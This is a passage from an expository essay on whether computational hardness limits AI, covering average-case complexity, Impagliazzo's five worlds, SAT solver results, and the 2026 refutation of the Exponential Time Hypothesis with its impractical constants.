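> the probability that it takes more than T steps on an input of length n is at most p(n) / Tᶜ.

Both versions of the algorithm above pass this test. On the slower machine, the one bad input has probability 2⁻ⁿ and takes 2²ⁿ steps, so c = 1/2 is small enough. Impagliazzo interprets the definition as a limit on how easily someone can find instances that are hard for the algorithm. Finding one by random sampling takes time that grows as some power of the time the algorithm then needs to solve it.

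A claim that a problem is easy or hard on average must specify a distribution of inputs. Levin proved that there is a distribution on which good average performance would require good worst-case performance. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi later found a simple example, which gives more probability to inputs with shorter descriptions. "The first input of length n on which this algorithm is slowest" is a short description, so the worst input always gets a noticeable share of the probability. Requiring an algorithm to do well on average under every distribution therefore amounts to requiring P = NP.

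Theorists usually consider only samplable distributions, those from which an efficient randomized program can draw instances. Bogdanov and Trevisan think one can argue that any distribution found in nature is samplable. If any problem in NP is hard on average under some samplable distribution, then so is every NP-hard problem, because we can translate the hard instances into instances of the NP-hard problem. The resulting distribution may be very unnatural, so SAT could be hard on average under it but easy under the distribution that an engineer's work produces.

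### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo described five worlds that were all consistent with what theorists could prove in 1995. They differ in how easy it is to find hard instances of NP problems. He illustrates them with a Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve and then showing the class the answer. The definitions use one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on nearly all inputs.

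| World | What is true in it | How Grouse fares |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse could show the class |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Grouse may need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Grouse can easily pose hard problems but can't solve them either |
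| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers can't agree on a secret in public | Grouse can pose hard problems and reveal the answers |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | Grouse and a favorite pupil can agree in open class on a problem that only they can answer |

In Algorithmica, a chip designer could get an optimal layout by stating what counts as a good one, and a computer could find a proof in roughly the time it takes to write it down. Computers could learn any task that follows a simple rule from examples of people doing it. Nobody could keep a secret with a code. The hardness argument would fail at premise 2.

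In Heuristica, P ≠ NP but typical instances are easy. Premises 1 and 2 could therefore both hold while premise 3 failed for most tasks, so P ≠ NP alone cannot establish premise 3.

Impagliazzo gives two reasons why life in Heuristica might still be harder than in Algorithmica. One is that the time needed to solve a problem may depend on how long it took to think up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution leads to the next problem, as might happen in a long research program. If the first problem takes an hour to think up, solving it takes two, so the second problem has three hours of work behind it. Solving the second takes six hours, so the third has nine hours behind it. The total triples each time, and the eleventh problem has about 59,000 hours behind it, or nearly seven years.

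The other reason is that optimization selects unusual instances. An engineer who wants the smallest circuit for a job must be able to check whether a candidate circuit does it. In Heuristica, the checker works on most circuits, but the engineer only cares about the smallest ones, and it may fail on exactly those.

In Pessiland, general-purpose methods would fail in most fields, and people would make slow progress by studying each field closely and accepting imperfect rules of thumb. Some general tools would still work. For example, a computer could learn to imitate an unknown program by observing its inputs and outputs. Minicrypt would allow digital signatures and private messages between people who already shared a key. Cryptomania would also allow secure electronic voting and anonymous digital money. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to our world, because nobody had broken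 the codes that people use to agree on secrets in public. But even in these three worlds, planning a journey or designing a drug would not necessarily produce hard instances.

Theorists have not ruled out Heuristica. The best progress concerns the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP with questions that alternate a fixed number of times between "is there a move" and "for every reply". Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if all these problems are easy on average, algorithms can solve every instance in about 2^(cn/log n) steps for some constant c. This is faster than exhaustive search but much slower than polynomial time.

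Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* that closing the remaining gap is equivalent to answering a question about data compression. The question concerns the task, roughly, of telling strings that a short program can print within t steps from strings that no comparably short program can print even within a longer time limit. The task is easier if the longer limit is much larger than t, such as t², and harder if it is only slightly larger. Ruling out this version of Heuristica requires showing that a fast algorithm for the easier task yields one for the harder task. Goldberg and colleagues also proved that a large family of standard proof techniques cannot show this.

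### Smoothed analysis

Average-case results are open to the objection that real instances are not random. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 partly to meet it. They wanted to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case. The calculation has four steps:

1. An adversary picks any instance at all, including the worst one.
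2. We add a small random error to each number in it. The typical size of the error, relative to the numbers, is σ.
3. We work out the algorithm's average running time over these random errors.
4. We repeat this for every instance the adversary could have picked, and take the largest of the averages.

This is worst-case analysis when σ is zero. When σ is very large, the errors outweigh the adversary's choice and the instance is effectively random. Spielman and Teng proved that, for one version of the simplex method, the result is at most a polynomial in the size of the instance and 1/σ.

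A toy example shows how random errors help. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps unless some quantity lies within 2⁻ⁿ of a critical value, in which case it takes 2ⁿ. An adversary sets the quantity exactly at the critical value, and we then shift it by a random amount chosen uniformly from an interval of width σ. The band where the algorithm is slow is 2 × 2⁻ⁿ wide, so the chance of landing in it is at most 2 × 2⁻ⁿ/σ. Multiplying this by 2ⁿ steps gives 2/σ, so the average is at most n² + 2/σ, even though the worst case is still exponential. If σ is one thousandth, the slow cases add at most 2,000 steps to the average.

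This is good evidence about tasks whose data come from measurements, such as prices, distances and demand forecasts, but it doesn't mean that every NP-hard problem is easy. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking proved in 2004 that, roughly speaking, an optimization problem with yes-or-no choices has polynomial smoothed running time exactly when some algorithm solves it in polynomial time whenever its numbers are small. Packing a bag with a weight limit meets this condition, but the traveling salesman problem doesn't, unless fast randomized algorithms exist for all of NP. Logical formulas have no numbers to change slightly, and if an engineer checking a chip randomly changed a few clauses, the formula would describe a different chip.

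### What SAT solvers achieve

For formulas, the best evidence comes from running SAT solvers, which engineers routinely use in computer security, theorem proving and program verification. Gwern notes that planning problems translated into SAT can have millions of variables and clauses and still be solvable. The number of possible assignments for a million variables has about 301,000 digits.

Most of these programs use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The solver guesses a value for one variable and fills in every value that the guess forces. For example, if x is true and one clause is "not x or y", then y must be true. When the forced values contradict each other, the solver works out which guesses led to the contradiction, adds a new clause that forbids that combination, and goes back to change a guess. A new clause with ten parts rules out one in every 1,024 assignments to the whole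 formula, including any the solver would otherwise have tried later.

Researchers compare solvers at regular competitions. In *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) report that the best single-processor solver settled 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. The best parallel solver settled 337 within 1,000 seconds each. For a "no" answer, single-processor solvers had to supply a proof of unsatisfiability, which a separate program checked. Some runs crashed because huge formulas or proofs exhausted the memory, so not every failure was due to a hard search.

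These figures do not show what share of industrial formulas solvers can handle, because the competitions select formulas partly by difficulty. For 2026, the SAT Competition required each team to submit 20 new formulas. At least ten had to be too hard for an older solver, MiniSat, to settle in a minute but easy enough for the team's own solver to settle within an hour. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* reports that the organizers of a competition for a related type of problem also limited the number of easy instances, because solvers had settled many of the previous year's instances almost at once. The competitions therefore leave out much of the routine work that solvers do well, along with some hopeless formulas.

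The 2026 results also show how much additional hardware helps. The figures come from SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by the research group that developed the winning parallel solver.

| Processor cores | Time limit per formula | Maximum processor time | Formulas settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 seconds | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| 32 | 1,000 seconds | 32,000 seconds | 300 |
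| 800 | 200 seconds | 160,000 seconds | 301 |

The rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* allowed for 300 to 600 formulas, so we should compare these counts with each other and not with the 2025 results. Going from 32 cores to 800 allowed five times as much processor time, but only a fifth as long to answer, and settled one more formula. The runner-up with 32 cores settled 282 formulas, 18 fewer than the 32-core winner, which had added a tool that detects symmetries in a formula. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which better methods brought larger gains than more computing power.

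Some small formulas are too hard for ordinary CDCL solvers. Suppose 21 pigeons must each have a hole, there are 20 holes, and no two pigeons may share. A person can see by counting that this is impossible. The formula for this problem has only 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that for formulas of this type, the shortest proof by resolution grows exponentially with the number of holes. Resolution is the rule by which CDCL solvers derive new clauses, so a plain CDCL solver cannot finish in a practical amount of time at this size. A solver that detects symmetries can use the fact that the pigeons are interchangeable to avoid repeating the same work for each of them, and so settle the formula quickly.

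As a result, practitioners now treat NP-completeness differently. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow recalls a famous cartoon from a 1979 textbook in which an employee who can't find a fast algorithm points to a crowd of famous computer scientists who have failed too. The cartoon implied that one should give up, but Fortnow now treats an NP-completeness proof as a reason to try other approaches, because good tools often solve practical instances. In a November 2026 post on the same blog, he asked what people could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they could not already do by other means. He also predicted that no version of the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis will ever beat CDCL in practice.

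In December 2026, Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could coexist with useful solvers. He claimed only that this was possible, but the record of SAT solvers suggests that useful solvers do exist for much of engineering.

### Why the solvers succeed

Researchers have several explanations for why industrial formulas are easy to solve, but none is fully satisfactory. If they knew why, they could predict which other tasks would be easy.

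One explanation, which Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed in 2003, is that many practical formulas have a small "backdoor", a few variables whose correct values let simple rules settle the rest. They found a backdoor of only 12 variables in a logistics-planning formula with 6,783. Those 12 variables have 4,096 possible assignments, which a computer can try almost instantly.

But the solver does not know which 12 variables to use, and finding them may be hard. A small backdoor also doesn't guarantee that a formula is easy to solve. In 2005, Philip Kilby and colleagues reported that difficulty did not appear to depend on the size of backdoors of this type, but seemed to depend on the size of "strong" backdoors. A strong backdoor is a set of variables that lets simple rules settle the formula whatever values those variables take. Their experiments used an older search method,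 so the results may not hold for CDCL.

Another explanation is low treewidth. A formula can be drawn as a network, with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. Treewidth measures how far this network is from being a tree, which has no loops. If the treewidth is k, an algorithm can split the formula into overlapping pieces of at most k + 1 variables and combine their solutions, in time that grows roughly as 2ᵏ times the number of variables. At k = 10, a million variables are manageable. The guarantee is proven, but it explains too little. CDCL solvers don't use this algorithm, and solvers also settle many industrial formulas whose treewidth seems far too large for 2ᵏ steps to be feasible.

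The third explanation is modular structure. Engineers build chips and programs from parts with few connections between them, so the variables in the resulting formulas fall into groups, with many clauses linking variables in the same group and few linking different groups. Researchers have confirmed that industrial formulas have such groups and that solvers tend to be faster when the groups are more distinct. However, Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved in 2016 that SAT remains NP-hard for formulas with strong modular structure. They also showed that random unsatisfiable formulas from a popular model of modular structure almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs, so CDCL solvers fail on them. Industrial formulas must have some further property that makes them easy.

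Neither side therefore has a general rule for which tasks solvers can handle. A critic of the hardness argument can point to many tasks that solvers already handle, but can't yet say which new tasks solvers will be able to handle.

### Hard distributions and hostile opponents

A defender of the hardness argument can accept all of this and reply that the success of solvers on some tasks is no evidence about others. Hardness theorems don't establish whether typical cases are easy or hard. Some simple distributions do appear to be hard. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention random formulas with certain ratios of clauses to variables, which theorists believe are hard, though nobody has proved it. Aaronson observes that "exponential" has usually meant slow in practice, so a defender can fairly ask for a reason to treat a new problem as an exception.

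The record of successes is also a biased sample. People translate a task into SAT when they expect a solver to work, and they keep using solvers where they do work. Chip designers avoid designs that they can't check. Tasks that nobody has managed to formulate, or that people tried and abandoned, don't appear in any competition. An AI that does things people cannot will face some instances from outside this sample. Impagliazzo's circuit example adds to the worry, since strong optimization may lead an agent to unusual instances.

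The worst case matters when an opponent chooses the problems, and the average over a distribution is then the wrong measure. Gwern gives the example of quicksort, a sorting method that usually takes about n log n steps but takes about n² on certain lists. An attacker who sends such lists to a server that uses quicksort can bring it to a halt. An agent in a war, a market or a lawsuit faces rivals who would like to exploit its worst cases in the same way.

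This is the defender's best reply, but it depends on two conditions. First, the rival has to be able to find hard instances. This takes a lot of computation in Heuristica and little in Pessiland, though in Pessiland the rival won't know the answers either. Second, the rival has to make the agent solve the instance, and an agent can often refuse it, compete on a different problem, or settle for a rough answer.

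A program can sometimes also randomize. Quicksort works by repeatedly picking one item and dividing the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after it. If the program picks the item at random, the expected time is about n log n on every list of n items. Randomization is unlikely to make an NP-hard problem fast to solve on every instance, because that would give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP, and most theorists think there is none.

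### Why P ≠ NP may not be enough

To derive average-case hardness from P ≠ NP, a defender would have to settle what Bogdanov and Trevisan call a major open question. The usual kind of proof would show how to turn any algorithm that solves most instances into one that solves them all. The reverse implication is easy to prove. If some NP problem is hard on average, then P ≠ NP.

Theorists can do this for some problems. The permanent, the function in the VP ≠ VNP theorem, is a good example. Suppose a program computes the permanent correctly for nearly all 2-by-2 tables, doing arithmetic modulo some large prime, but we want the permanent of a particular table A on which it may fail. We choose a random table R and ask the program for the permanents of A + R, A + 2R and A + 3R. Each of these tables, taken by itself, is completely random, so the program very probably gets all three right. The permanent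 of A + tR is a quadratic polynomial in t, which we can call q(t), and three values determine a quadratic. We get the permanent of A from

> q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3).

For an n-by-n table, n + 1 values are enough. So if the permanent is hard on any tables, it must be hard on a noticeable fraction of them.

Bogdanov and Trevisan report that similar methods make worst-case and average-case hardness equivalent for PSPACE and for exponential time. This helps the defender, because if PSPACE contains problems that are hard in the worst case, it also contains problems that are hard on random inputs. But theorists build those problems to have the algebraic structure the methods need, so the result doesn't show that typical positions in a particular board game are hard.

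For NP-complete problems, the same approach probably fails. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow, and later Bogdanov and Trevisan, studied methods that, like the one above, fix all their questions in advance. If such a method worked for an NP-complete problem, then, roughly, every unsatisfiable formula would have short evidence that it is unsatisfiable, which most theorists consider very unlikely. This result does not rule out methods that choose later questions based on earlier answers, or that examine the code of the algorithm they use. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) repeats the assessment that methods that treat the algorithm as a black box are unlikely to exist for these problems.

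Miklós Ajtai found a worst-case to average-case connection in 1996 for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some cryptography relies on it, but nobody has shown that those lattice problems are NP-complete. So even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave Heuristica possible.

### Showing that a real task is hard on average

Anyone who calls a real task hard on average therefore has to describe where its instances come from. Fortnow's example is searching for 300 mutual friends on Facebook. The NP-completeness proof translates 3-SAT into networks made up of groups of three mutual strangers, in which nearly all pairs of people from different groups are friends. No real friendship network looks like this, so although the proof shows that the search is hard on some networks, it gives no reason to expect those networks on Facebook.

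Levin's theory uses a stricter type of translation that avoids this problem. It starts from a problem and distribution already believed hard, and requires the new task to produce each translated instance at least as often as the translation does, up to a polynomial factor. Then an algorithm that failed only on rare instances of the new task would also fail only rarely on the old one. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that researchers have not yet found ways to apply the theory to natural problems with natural distributions, so a defender will usually have to rely on experiments. These should use instances from the task itself, at the sizes that matter, and report the fraction that the best methods fail to solve within a stated time. They should also test several different methods, since the pigeon formula would look intractable to anyone who had tried only plain CDCL.

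If the difficulty is supposed to come from an opponent, the defender should instead show that the opponent can find hard instances with feasible effort and that the agent cannot get around them. Adams expects hard problems to constrain any AI. Whether they will depends on how often hard instances occur, but the essay does not describe a distribution or report any such test.

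## Growth rates and problems of a fixed size

Hardness theorems describe how running time grows as the input size n increases without limit, but every instance that anyone has to solve has a fixed size. An NP-hardness proof therefore doesn't show that a particular 500-variable formula is out of reach. Premise 3 of the hardness argument often seems plausible because people mistake a growth rate for a limit at a fixed size.

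Theorists write O(n²) for a running time that is at most some constant times n² once n is large enough. The definition does not specify the constant or where "large enough" begins. An algorithm could take a trillion years on every input shorter than a million digits and still run in O(n²) time. Another could answer all those inputs immediately and take 2ⁿ steps on every longer one. Nobody could tell from the bounds alone which of the two to use on an input of a given size.

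### Lookup tables

If a problem has only finitely many instances, an algorithm can store the answers in a table and look them up. The number of steps then has a fixed maximum, which theorists call constant time. A finite problem therefore can't be NP-hard unless P = NP, which is why hardness theorems about chess concern n-by-n boards.

With three variables, 3-SAT has eight possible clauses. A formula may include or omit each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 formulas, and a table of 256 rows settles them all. The table grows quickly with more variables:

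| Variables | Possible clauses | Rows in the table | Assignments to try without a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 8 |
| 4 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 16 |
| 5 | 80 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 32 |
| 7 | 280 | about 1.9 × 10⁸⁴ | 128 |

At seven variables, the lookup table has more rows than the observable universe has atoms (roughly 10⁸⁰), so the "constant time" method is infeasible. Exhaustive search takes exponential time as the number of variables grows, but it can easily settle any one of these seven-variable formulas by trying at most 128 assignments.

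Aaronson considers a similar table for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and must decide whether it is a person or a machine. If the conversation is limited to 10²⁰ bits, a generous limit, a table could hold a suitable reply for every possible history of the conversation, and a program that looked up its replies would pass. So no theorem about what computers cannot compute at all could show that machines must fail the test. But the table would need roughly 2 to the power 10²⁰ entries.

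Aaronson concludes that a skeptic has to claim that any program able to pass the test needs time, memory or code length that grows exponentially with the length of the test. He knows of no compelling evidence for this. He also doubts that it makes sense to extend the test to conversations of unlimited length, since people can only talk for so long. Defenders of the hardness argument likewise have to estimate how many steps and how much memory the best method needs at the sizes that a task involves.

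### Constant factors and crossover points

The crossover point of two algorithms is the input size at which the one whose running time grows more slowly becomes faster. Aaronson gives the example of a polynomial algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps and an exponential one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ. At n = one billion, the exponential algorithm takes about 22,000 steps, while the polynomial one takes a number of steps with 90,001 digits. The polynomial algorithm becomes faster only at about n = 31 trillion.

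Exponents like these are rare in practice, and even a huge constant factor makes little difference against ordinary exponential growth. For example, 2ⁿ overtakes 1,000n³ at n = 24. Making the constant 10²⁷ times as large, which gives 10³⁰n³, delays the crossover only to n = 121.

Constants matter far more when two growth rates are nearly equal, as in two other results of October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. A clever method takes about n² steps, and theorists had conjectured that no algorithm could improve on the exponent 2. They had conjectured the same about the exponent 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places. Bill Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic refuted both conjectures, with algorithms that take O(n^1.9992) and O(n^2.9995)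 steps. Even with no extra overhead, the first algorithm would halve the running time only on a list of 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers, or about 10³⁷⁶, and the second only on a map with about 10⁶⁰² places.

### A theorem that does apply at a fixed size

Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved a rare theorem that limits every possible machine on problems of one particular size. It first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis, and they published it in a journal in 2002. The theorem concerns a logical language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers. In this language one can write that one number comes directly after another, or that a number belongs to a set, and combine such statements with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". For example, "For every finite set there is a number outside it" is a true sentence in this language.

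The task is to decide whether a given sentence is true. Stockmeyer and Meyer showed that any circuit that does this correctly for every sentence of up to 610 symbols has at least 10¹²⁵ gates, where each gate combines two bits into one. Nobody could build such a circuit, because it would need far more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The proof starts from the fact that there are 2 to the power 2ᵐ yes-or-no functions of m bits, far more than the number of small circuits, so most of these functions need around 2ᵐ/m gates. The language is expressive enough that a fairly short sentence can define one of these hard functions and state that its value on a given input is "yes". A circuit that decides all sentences of that length can therefore compute the hard function, so it must be at least as large as the smallest circuit for that function.

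This theorem needs no unproved assumption, and it covers lookup tables, because a table is one way to build a circuit. But it is a worst-case result, and the program MONA decides many of the sentences that engineers actually write in this language. Theorists have no comparable theorem for SAT or any other problem in NP. To show in the same way that 500-variable formulas are out of reach, a defender of the hardness argument would have to prove that every circuit for 3-SAT at that size has at least, say, 10⁴⁰ gates.

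### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) shows how far apart growth rates and practical running times can be. To see what the hypothesis meant, consider how algorithms for 3-SAT had improved on exhaustive search. Take a clause such as "x or y or z". In any satisfying assignment, either x is true, or x is false and y is true, or both are false and z is true. The three cases leave n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3 variables to set. If T(n) is the number of cases an algorithm may have to examine, then

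> T(n) = T(n − 1) + T(n − 2) + T(n − 3),

which grows roughly as 1.84ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ. John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a branching algorithm that Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published in 1985, which brought the base down to the golden ratio, about 1.618. Later algorithms brought it to about 1.3. The table leaves out each method's overhead.

| Method | Steps at n = 100 | Time at a billion steps per second |
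|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, 2ⁿ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |
| Simple branching, 1.84ⁿ | 3 × 10²⁶ | about 9 billion years |
| The 1985 algorithm, 1.618ⁿ | 8 × 10²⁰ | about 25,000 years |
| Later algorithms, about 1.3ⁿ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | about 4 minutes |

All four methods take exponential time, so the differences between them don't matter to the theoretical question of whether 3-SAT needs exponential time, but they do determine whether someone can solve a 100-variable formula in a reasonable time.

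Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the ETH in 1999. It states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps, which would mean that the base in the table cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, in which clauses may have up to k parts. It states that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Algorithms could then hardly improve on exhaustive search when clauses are long enough. SETH implies ETH.

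The evidence for ETH was weaker than the evidence for P ≠ NP. In notes drafted about two years before the refutation, Gasarch wrote that he believed ETH because many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, and because he simply thought it was true. He had a better reason to believe P ≠ NP, which is that a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. He wished for a similar theorem to support ETH but doubted that one was possible.

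### The refutation of October 2026

OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day. For every fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a k-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses is satisfiable, and even counts the satisfying assignments. As Fortnow reports on Computational Complexity, it takes at most

> (n + m)^O(1) × 2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

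steps. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so for every c > 0 the exponent eventually falls below cn. ETH is therefore false, and so is SETH.

OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the one in the main text with an example small enough to check by hand. The formula is "(x or y) and (y or z)", and five of its eight assignments make it true. We can't count the assignments for each clause separately and multiply, because the clauses share y. The algorithm gets around this in four steps:

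1. Give the clause "u or v" the score u + v − uv, which is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Multiplying the scores of the two clauses and adding up over all eight assignments gives 5, the right count.
2. In the second clause only, replace y by the blend (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is an adjustable number. The total is now 5 − 2T.
3. Set T = 1. The second clause now mentions only z, so the formula splits into two independent parts. The part with x and y has three good assignments and the part with z has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3.
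4. Follow the line back from T = 1 to T = 0. It has slope −2, so its height at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5.

Splitting a formula saves a lot of work. Two separate parts with 50 variables each have 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments in total, while a single formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰. But the clauses of a hard formula tie its variables together so tightly that no value of T splits it cleanly. Finding the slope also takes a lot of computation, because it involves both parts again. These two problems use up most of the saving. The remaining saving divides the exponent by a number that grows a little more slowly than √log n.

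At realistic sizes, this improvement over exhaustive search is almost nothing. If the constant hidden in the O is 1, the exponent is n multiplied by log log n / √log n, compared with a multiplier of 1 for exhaustive search. The value of the multiplier depends on whether the logarithms are base 2 or natural, as in OpenAI's paper.

| n | Multiplier, base 2 | Multiplier, natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
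| 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| 65,536 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 10¹² | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 10⁸⁰ | 0.49 | 0.38 |

For a million variables, the new bound is about 2^967,000 steps if its logarithms are base 2, compared with 2^1,000,000 for exhaustive search. With natural logarithms, it is about 2^706,000. The existing 1.3ⁿ methods take about 2^379,000 steps, and even with natural logarithms the new bound would not be lower than theirs until n reached about 10⁸⁴.

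The hidden constant is much larger than one. Dias and Lima calculated that if it were 2, OpenAI's general bound would improve on exhaustive search only for formulas with more than about 10³² variables. The threshold would be about 10¹²⁶ variables for a constant of 3 and about 10³⁵¹⁷ for a constant of 10.

According to Szeider, the algorithm in the main text is exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2 to the power 10¹⁰ variables. The faster algorithm, in an appendix, has the cutoff mentioned earlier, 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which comes from one of its settings. The algorithm takes the base-2 logarithm of the formula's size, rounds it up, divides it by 2¹⁷ = 131,072 and rounds down. When the result is zero, the algorithm has no shortcut and tries every assignment.

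Passing this cutoff does not yet make the algorithm faster than exhaustive search. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. They found that the proof guarantees an improvement only when n + m is more than about 2 to the power 10⁹, a number with about a billion binary digits.

Anthropic's algorithm has different constants, but they are no more practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates the input size at which it becomes faster than the best earlier algorithms, rather than exhaustive search. For formulas with equal numbers of variables and clauses, this crossover point was about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, and improvements to the algorithm lowered it to about 2⁴²⁰. For 3-SAT in general, the improved estimate is still 2 to the power 8.6 × 10⁹ variables.

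Better constants alone will not close this gap. Majdoddin defined a broad family of methods that includes Anthropic's and showed that, counting only the main term of the running time, none of them offers any gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. A usable algorithm would need a new idea that is not in the October results, though someone may find one.

So theorists had to reverse a belief that had guided their field for 27 years, even though no formula became easier to solve. The earlier improvement from 1.618ⁿ to 1.3ⁿ cut the running time from millennia to minutes, but the growth was still exponential.

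Lower bounds have the same weakness. Even if ETH is true, it does not rule out a useful algorithm, because it does not specify c. If 3-SAT needed 2^(n/1,000,000) steps, ETH would hold, yet a formula with ten million variables would take about a thousand steps. P ≠ NP guarantees even less, because it allows growth rates between polynomial and exponential. An algorithm for SAT that took n^(log₂ n) steps would be consistent with P ≠ NP and would solve a 100-variable formula in about five hours at a billion steps per second.

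### Results that depended on ETH and SETH

Hundreds of theorems have the form "if ETH is true, no algorithm solves this problem faster than a given bound". The usual proof translates 3-SAT into the new problem and checks how much the translation enlarges the instance. If a formula with n variables becomes a map with N points, where N is about n², then a 2^(cn) lower bound for 3-SAT becomes a lower bound for the map problem with about √N in the exponent.

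Fortnow notes that under ETH, finding k mutual friends among n people takes time roughly equal to n raised to a power proportional to k, so one cannot do much better than trying every group of k. Fortnow also notes that under SETH, some problems with well-known n² methods have no method with a smaller exponent. One is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one text into another.

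The refutation removed the support for these theorems' conclusions but did not show that the conclusions are false. Fast algorithms for edit distance would have given fast algorithms for k-SAT, but the translation does not work in reverse, so the October algorithms do not help compute edit distances.

Most of the ETH results survive in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). According to SH, no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. To refute it, an algorithm would have to reduce the exponent from L to something like L^0.99. The October algorithms only divide the exponent by a factor that grows more slowly than √log n, and every fixed power of n eventually outgrows that. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠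 W[1]* (2026) also notes that the new algorithms do not save a fixed power.

Brunner and colleagues worked out what many of the old lower bounds become. In the table, 2^(o(n)) means any running time that eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c > 0, and 2^(o(√n)) is defined the same way with √n in place of n.

| Problem | Running time ruled out under ETH | Running time ruled out under SH |
|---|---|---|
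| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Coloring a network of n points with three colors so that neighbors differ | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| A round trip through every point of a network drawn without crossing lines | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| The shortest tour of n points on a flat map | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |

Brunner and colleagues contrast these small changes with the claim in a *WIRED* headline that decades of computer science research had become "irrelevant". But SH is also an unproved assumption, and theorists believe it for much the same reason they believed ETH, which is that nobody has found a faster algorithm.

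A few conclusions did turn out to be false. In Cluster Editing, one adds or removes at most k links in a network to divide it into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. The best method took about 1.62ᵏ steps, ignoring less important factors and terms. Researchers had conjectured that a method subexponential in k existed, but others then showed that this would be impossible if ETH were true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to turn any algorithm for 3-SAT into one for Cluster Editing. Combined with the October algorithms, this gives the conjectured subexponential method.

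For other problems, the gain is lost when the problem is translated into a formula. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses tasks in which the chosen points of a network must form a single connected piece. The natural formula for connectedness uses about n log n variables for n points. Substituting n log n for n in OpenAI's bound gives an exponent of about n√log n × log log n, which is larger than n because the translation multiplies the number of variables by log n, while the new algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of less than √log n.

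Ten years earlier, theorists had argued in public about how far to trust such assumptions. In February 2016 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi published a letter, "The Moral Hazard of Complexity-Theoretic Assumptions". Fortnow's reply, *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), describes the letter as a complaint mainly about press reports that oversold theoretical results. One example was the report that nobody could improve on the standard method for edit distance, which theorists had shown only by assuming SETH.

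Fortnow agreed that nobody could be completely confident in SETH or in the Unique Games Conjecture, an assumption about approximate solutions. But he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove such assumptions soon, "so they do point to the extreme hardness" of problems like edit distance. His forecast was reasonable, since nobody disproved SETH for another ten years and the Unique Games Conjecture turned out to be true. Inferring hardness from it was less safe, because SETH was already false in 2016, and the failure to disprove it reflected the methods that people had tried by then.

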